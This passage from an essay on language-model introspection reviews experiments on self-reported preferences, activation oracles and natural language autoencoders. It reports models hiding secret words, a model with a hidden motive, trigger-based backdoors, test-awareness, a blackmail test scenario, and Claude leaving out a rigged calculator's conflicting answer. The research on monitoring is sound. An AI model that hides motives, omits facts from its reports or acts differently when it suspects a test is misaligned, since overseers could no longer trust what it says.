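| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices match the taught preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports match the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model already chose much as Gregor would but could report little about his preferences. By the later one it could report them well, although it had seen no examples of such reports. So a model can have a preference that guides its choices without being able to report it. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report the preferences well. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which nobody has explained.

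The gap at checkpoint 1000 may only appear when the model reports without reasoning first. The researchers had switched off written reasoning, and when they switched it on for testing, reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The model may have used its reasoning to try out some choices on Gregor's behalf and infer the weights from them. That would be self-interpretation, based on evidence the model had just produced. But this was a single run, and the researchers don't describe what the model wrote.

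### Where the network keeps the preference

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter in more and more layers, starting from either end of the network. The later checkpoint's choices and reports responded five or six layers earlier than the first checkpoint's. Training had apparently moved the information about preferences towards the start of the network.

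This could matter because a layer can use only what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Suppose the mechanism that puts preferences into words is around the middle of the network. If Gregor's preference for high prices enters the stream after that point, it can still affect the choice between two machines, but the mechanism can't use it to report the preference.

The researchers tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which could not report its preferences accurately when they trained adapters on all 40 layers. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers left the correlation between reports and choices at about zero or below, so smaller adapters do not explain the improvement. This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints because the researchers controlled which layers could learn the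 preference. It remains unclear why ordinary training sometimes puts the preference in the early layers.

None of the training runs of Google's Gemma-4-31B showed the delay. The model's reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor. However, Atkinson and colleagues examined the adapter from a run with accurate reports, and its preferences were also stored in earlier layers.

### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

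An accurate report might still come from a different source than the one that drives the choices. To look for a shared source, Atkinson and colleagues trained a small new adapter on each of the two checkpoints, using the same new character and the same examples. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

They then measured how much each part of the new adapter contributed to each task. They ran the model with the adapter at seven strengths between off and on, and gave each number in the adapter's output the score

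a = (1/7) Σ_k δ_k · g_k

Here δ_k is the number itself at strength k. The gradient g_k tells how much a slight increase in the number would change the distance between the model's answer and the answer it gives with the adapter fully on. (The researchers also add up the scores over all token positions.) Putting the scores together gives one long vector for choosing and another for reporting, and their cosine similarity is

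S = (a_choice · a_report) / (|a_choice| |a_report|)

S is 1 if the same parts matter equally for both tasks, and about 0 if the parts that matter for one task are unrelated to those that matter for the other.

The average was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, the adapter contributed most to both reports and choices in layer 38 of 64. In the others, it also contributed most to reports in layer 38, but it contributed most to choices in layer 49.

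These scores only estimate the effect of removing a part, so the researchers also removed parts and measured the effect. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. The parts that mattered for choosing therefore also helped produce the reports.

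The test can't yet show whether a particular report is trustworthy. The two groups' scores overlap, and an average of 0.34 still leaves most of the pattern unshared. The difference in S could also partly reflect something else that changed between checkpoints, because every accurate model came from the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the earlier. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in another analysis, which compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint. Characters with higher similarity tended to get more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

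They suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from what drives its choices. For example, Claude would be a correct confabulator if someone had trained it to recite a correct description of how it adds.

### One cause, three ways to use it

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett extend their worry about bypassing from injected concepts to fine-tuning. Training a model to take risks might also teach it "I am risk-seeking". A model that had learned this would keep reporting that it takes risks even if it somehow stopped taking them. In a summary of *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues call this "cached self-knowledge" and say they can't rule it out for their own results.

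Gregor's taste for high prices could reach the model's report in three ways:

- *A separate description.* Training left one record that guides the choices and another that the model recites. If someone erased the taste from the first, the model would stop buying expensive machines but would still report that it likes them.
- *A single record.* The model combines the record with the prices of two machines when it has to choose, and turns the same record into a number when it has to report. Erasing the taste would change both.
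- *A live reading.* The model weighs the two machines while it prepares its report, and detects how much the price is counting. The prompt allows for this, because it shows two options and asks how heavily the model weighted each attribute in its decision.

High attribution similarity is evidence against a separate description, at least for the accurate models as a group. But similarity would be high with either a single record or a live reading, so it can't show that a model monitors its decisions. Singh and colleagues also conclude that the original experiment leaves open whether the reports involve any second-order representation.

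For simpler preferences, a shared cause can produce both the choices and the reports without any monitoring. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained an adapter that made Gemma 3 12B prefer either risky or safe options. The model could then also report which it preferred. They found that the adapter added nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the text was about, even in a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. In the safe version, this vector made words such as "cautious" more likely. Adding a single vector without any adapter produced both the choices and the self-descriptions.

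In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same for models trained to write insecure code. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and each did little to produce self-reports about the other behaviour. So the training doesn't seem to have activated a general ability in the models to observe themselves.

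When such a model must answer "risk or safety?" in one word, a vector that stands for risk could make it output "risk". Its choices and its report would share a cause, but the report would not be based on its choices or its preference. This explanation works less well for Gregor, because making a single word more likely would not produce −100 for noise and +60 for price, along with different numbers for 99 other characters.

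The simplest explanation of the accurate reports seems to be that a single record produces both the choices and the reports. Whether that falls short of self-knowledge depends on what the report is about. A taste for expensive machines is a lasting disposition, and a record that produces the choices is about as good a candidate for the taste itself as anything in a network. A model that bases its report on this record is reporting the right thing. But Claude's statement that it carried the 1 was about a particular event, and a record of how Claude usually adds would produce a false report whenever Claude added differently.

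### Changing the state without training

Researchers could test whether a model's reports come from what drives its choices by changing a preference while the model runs, since a description stored during training would not change with it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B that would make this possible. They had the model choose between two tasks, adding the direction at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the strength and sign. They measured choices, so it is an open question whether the model's account of its preferences would have changed too.

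*Don't Ask* (2026) made a comparable change to emotional states by steering models along directions that represent emotions. The models' numerical ratings of those emotions changed as expected. Stored self-descriptions can't explain this, because the models' training had not changed. However, a rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for a different emotion than with the probe for the emotion being rated. Asking the question also disturbed the states that the models were supposed to rate. These reports therefore respond to the model's current state, but they are less informative about which state it is than the reports about Gregor are about his weights.

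### What sixteen choices reveal

The reports about Gregor contain information that isn't in the conversation. But Singh and colleagues point out that an observer allowed to ask the model for more choices can also estimate the weights, which is how the researchers know them.

Estimating the weights from choices takes little computation. Atkinson and colleagues used 16 choices for each character, and each choice took the model a single token. For the reported weights, they averaged 24 reports of five numbers each. By checkpoint 3000, the estimates from choices matched the taught weights at 0.92. The reports probably don't count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, which requires them to be more reliable than any outside method that takes no more computation.

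People seem to do better against an observer who sees their choices. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, the weights people reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other participants saw all 100 of someone's choices and earned money for accurate guesses, but were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. However, these observers had to judge by eye, while the researchers scored everyone against a statistical model fitted to the same choices.

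### How far does this carry over?

A model's statement about Gregor Samsa's taste is a self-report in that it describes how the model decides when it plays Gregor. But the model might treat the question as one about a character it has read about. Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly because developers train chatbots to deny having preferences. They later ran similar experiments in which the models chose for themselves, and got similar results. Work by Gilg and colleagues also suggests that playing a character doesn't replace the model's ordinary way of choosing. The direction they found in the default assistant also steered the choices of six other personas, including an evil one whose preferences had a weak negative correlation (−0.15) with the assistant's.

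The simple form of the preferences is a more serious limit. Gregor's preferences are five fixed numbers that the model multiplies and adds, and it learned them through an adapter in one short stretch of training. Real preferences may depend on context or conflict with one another. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned to do so almost perfectly, but could not report that it had a trigger.

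*The Quine Test* (2026) examined preferences that models had without special training. One model wrote a description of itself, and a second model read it and answered 110 forced-choice questions. The description brought the second model's choices no closer to the first's than a generic prompt did, but a list of the first model's actual answers brought them closer. Descriptions based on the first model's recorded choices worked no better than those it wrote from self-knowledge. The models may therefore have known their preferences better than the self-descriptions suggest, and a page of prose may just be a poor way to convey 110 choices. A report of five numbers avoids this problem only because the researchers had set up the preferences so that five numbers described them completely.

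## Does any privilege remain when an outsider can read the activations?

An outsider can't tell from one conversation how strongly Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, but can estimate it well from sixteen of his choices. Whether a model has privileged access therefore depends on which outsider we compare it with, and it might have none compared with an outsider who has enough evidence. People keep some privacy because their skulls are closed, but researchers can record, alter and copy everything inside a neural network.

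### Five outsiders

The table ranks outsiders by what they may use. Each one also has everything that the outsiders above it have.

| The outsider has | What the model may still know that the outsider can't work out |
|---|---|
| One transcript | Gregor's weights, an injected thought, many of its future answers |
| A large record of the model's answers | An injected thought, many answers to new questions |
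| Another model trained on that record | An injected thought, some answers to new questions |
| The model's weights and all its activations | Nothing, though the model may need less computation |
| An exact copy in the same state | Nothing, and the model needs just as much computation |

Even an outside model trained on the record misses a good deal, as GPT-4o did when it predicted Llama's answers.

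Claude computes everything it writes about itself from its activations, using its weights. An outsider who has both can do the same calculation, so Claude can't report anything about its current state that this outsider couldn't work out. The outsider may even learn more than Claude can report, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced how Claude adds numbers.

Activations are lists of numbers, so an outsider who can read them still has to work out what they mean. If a model can interpret its own activations with less training or computation than anyone else needs, it still has a practical advantage.

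### Who explains a model best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests for such an advantage. The researchers froze one model, the target, and fine-tuned several others to explain it, including one that started as a copy of the target. Strictly speaking, the copy doesn't explain itself, because fine-tuning changes it while the target stays the same.

In the first task, the explainer describes a feature, meaning a direction in the target's residual stream. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers insert the direction into the explainer's input, where the vector for a word would normally go, and train the explainer to write the description. They then test it on new features and on whole activations, which it never saw in training.

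The table shows results for the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored the descriptions of features from 0 to 100. For whole activations, the score is 100 times the correlation between the target's actual activity and the activity predicted from the description.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
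| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned for chat | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained translation | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without one | not measured | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The copy beat Qwen and the much larger Llama, but it was no better than the previous version of the same model. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its chat-tuned relative beat its copy by 57.1 to 43.5. The advantage therefore seems to be shared by a family of similar models, and being the same model adds little or nothing.

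The copy also needed far fewer examples to learn. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own, lower final score. This matters because good descriptions of features are expensive to produce.

In the second task, the researchers have the target read "Paris is the capital of" and replace one of its activations with one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what. Qwen3-8B got this exactly right for itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B got it right for Qwen 54.1% of the time. In the third task, the explainer predicts how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen scored 83.4% on itself, and Llama scored 58.1% on Qwen. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen scored 56.7%.

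These two results probably don't come from reading activations. When the researchers trained Qwen on the second task without showing it the inserted activation, it still scored 59.9%, higher than Llama scored with it. In the hint task, the explainer sees only text. Self-simulation is more likely, since Qwen can work out its own answer to the question more accurately than Llama can.

### Tools that put activations into words

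In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In their example, developers have fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, a game in which it must get the user to guess a word, here "tree", without saying it. A second model, the oracle, reads the first model's activations and identifies both the aim of the game and the word.

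An oracle has to learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their method uses two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

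L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z = AV(h)

AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The researchers report the share of the variation in h that survives the round trip:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

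In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate tracing method supported this. An outsider could therefore learn something about the answer's origin that Claude had left out.

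The tool can also detect suspicions that a model doesn't express. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if researchers instead asked Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test, it might put together clues that it hadn't connected at the time, or answer dishonestly. Putting the clues together afterwards would be self-interpretation, and Claude could correctly conclude that it had been tested but be wrong about what it had thought at the time.

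Reading activations from outside also misses things. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude's responses expressed suspicion of a test more often than the autoencoder detected it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's statement did not mention the suspicion. The descriptions also include invented details, such as a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text.

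Still, activations seem to give outsiders information that is hard to get from behaviour. Anthropic had an AI auditor investigate a version of Claude with a hidden motive. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding out how fine-tuning had changed three models, one of which had learned to give bad medical advice. Three methods that used activations averaged grades of 2.67 to 3.55 out of 5. An investigator that could only question the models averaged 1.80, though it was allowed just five prompts.

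### Reading the state or rewriting the text

An outside reader might also succeed without learning anything about the target's inner workings. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined tests used to evaluate such tools in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). In a typical item, the target reads about the United States, and the tool has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. With Llama, a trained tool averaged 0.64 on six such tests. The same model also averaged 0.64 when it got the text and the question but no activations. With Ministral, the average was 0.61 for the tool and 0.68 for the model without activations.

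The tool may recover the text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion. Millicent Li and colleagues showed this was feasible by training a model to reconstruct the text, then answering from the reconstruction. On most of the tests, this method worked about as well as the trained tool.

They also looked at cases in which the tool has information that the target lacks. For example, if only the tool has learned which country a woman called Alice comes from, it may name that country when it reads the target's activations for "Alice". The tool is then reporting its own information as the target's, much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments offered common beliefs as their own reasons.

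Privileged access is hard to rule out when the tool that reads a model's activations starts as a copy of that model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such a tool shares the target's prior assumptions. In Anthropic's audit, the verbaliser started from the version of Claude with the hidden motive, so its weights already contained what that version had learned about the motive. Some of its success may therefore have come from information in its own weights rather than from the activations it read.

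*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses harder tests about things a model may have inferred but is unlikely to state, such as the native language of an essay's author. But a perceptive reader could also guess that from the essay. The Taboo models provide better evidence because the secret word never appears in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers trained on four original models to versions later fine-tuned to hide a word. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The verbalisers had never learned these secrets, so the information must have come from the activations.

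Blasi Núñez and colleagues found many of the secret words in the activations at positions before the user's message by having the verbaliser describe how the fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original's. The verbaliser mentioned most of the words far more often for the model hiding them than for the others. "Book" was an exception, since it came up for every model.

### Is it only a matter of format?

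Singh and colleagues think a model's advantage in explaining its own activations is weak evidence of introspection. Llama's layers already work with vectors in Llama's format, while Qwen first has to learn what those vectors stand for. Llama would therefore have an advantage even if it processed its own activations like any other input.

The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama support this. Its activations differ in size from the target's, so it needs a translation between the two. Training that translation in advance on ordinary text, without any explanations, raised the model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so much of its difficulty had evidently been with the format of the activations.

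Belinda Li, who also worked on the self-explanation experiments, accepts in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) that format matters but draws a different conclusion. Li says that a model has privileged access if it explains itself more faithfully than another model given the same resources for training and answering. A self-explainer can use its own format and the mechanisms by which it already understands language, while an outsider has to learn the format and approximate those mechanisms. For Li, this is why self-explanation should take fewer resources, which is what someone who wants to understand a model needs.

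The two sides largely agree about the facts. Suppose a woman can read her old diary, written in French, faster and with fewer mistakes than a friend who is still learning the language. It makes sense to ask her what the diary says, but this is no reason to think she has a special faculty for reading her own diary. Her French-speaking sister could read it just as well.

Singh and colleagues therefore seem right that the results on features don't show introspection in their strict sense. Li is right that the advantage could be useful, at least where no similar model is available to do the same job. Neither point settles the hint task, where there are no activations to read and format can't explain the result. If Qwen simulates itself there, it would have privileged access, but again without monitoring its own states.

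### Putting an exact copy to the test

Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if no outsider could do as well with the same computation. If outsiders may run the model, neither the hint task nor predicting the second letter of one's own answer qualifies. In the hint task, an outsider can ask Qwen the question with and without the hint, which takes two one-letter answers, while Qwen's own explanation takes a whole sentence.

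Describing features comes closer to showing privilege. The standard way to interpret a feature is to run the target on many texts and test candidate descriptions, so a trained explainer that writes one phrase saves much computation. The definition doesn't make clear whether the computation used to train the explainer should count. But Llama-3-8B can write the phrase equally well with the same amount of computation, so a copy of the target has no advantage over an outsider who uses Llama-3-8B.

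An exact copy creates a more general problem, because if it receives the same input and any injected vectors, it goes through the same computation as the original and produces the same report. If outsiders may use such a copy, no system could introspect, even one that monitored its own states perfectly. By the same reasoning, Maria would stop introspecting as soon as someone created a perfect duplicate of her in an identical room, which can't be right.

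Perhaps knowing that the copy is exact and in the same state counts as the special knowledge that Song and colleagues deny to outsiders. But that restriction can't cover all knowledge of the model's internals, because their own example lets the outsider use a probe and relies only on the probe requiring a lot of computation. The definition leaves open whether the restriction rules out using a copy.

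The copy answers questions about the original by consulting its own state, a method that assumes the two states match. Its earlier answers were right only because they did. If a researcher injects "bread" into the original but not into the copy, then asks the copy whether the original has an unusual thought, the copy wrongly answers no. The original needs no such assumption to report on itself. In Byrne's terms, it still has peculiar access, a method that works only in its own case, although it no longer has any advantage in reliability.

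Engineers could remove even this difference by sending the original's activations straight to the copy, much as they do with an activation oracle. The copy would then have the access that Armstrong imagined when he allowed that one person's inner scanner might connect to another person's mind. So a model's peculiar access to its own states depends on connections that its developers can change.

### Would it recognise its successor?

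A model's advantage in reading itself could extend to its later versions, since it extends to similar models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested something close to this by applying autoencoders trained on four open models to fine-tuned descendants of those models, without training the autoencoders further.

The autoencoders reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models about as well as those from the originals, and sometimes better. They did worse on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, where the share of variance explained fell by an average of 0.075 on ordinary prompts and by 0.309 on prompts about the game of Taboo, which those versions had learned to play.

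Heavy retraining had a much worse effect. Qwen2.5-Coder has the same size and origin as Qwen2.5-7B, but its developers trained it on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B no longer worked on it. An autoencoder made for one model may therefore not work on another, even if the two share an architecture and an ancestor.

A redesigned successor would probably be even harder for a model to read. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 had similar training and nearly the same design, but the larger one explained the smaller one's activations badly unless they were translated. Even with translation, it did much worse than a copy of the smaller model. A model would probably have to learn to read a redesigned successor, as any outsider would, although a good translation could give it a better starting point.

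All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The autoencoder results measure how well a description preserves an activation, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Nobody has followed a model's ability to explain itself through several generations of retraining.

A model that predicts its successor's behaviour by simulating itself should face similar limits, since it will be right only where the two would answer alike. Fine-tuning moved activations three to five times as far on prompts about the new behaviour as on ordinary ones. An older model would therefore be most likely to misjudge its successor on the subjects where training had changed the successor most.
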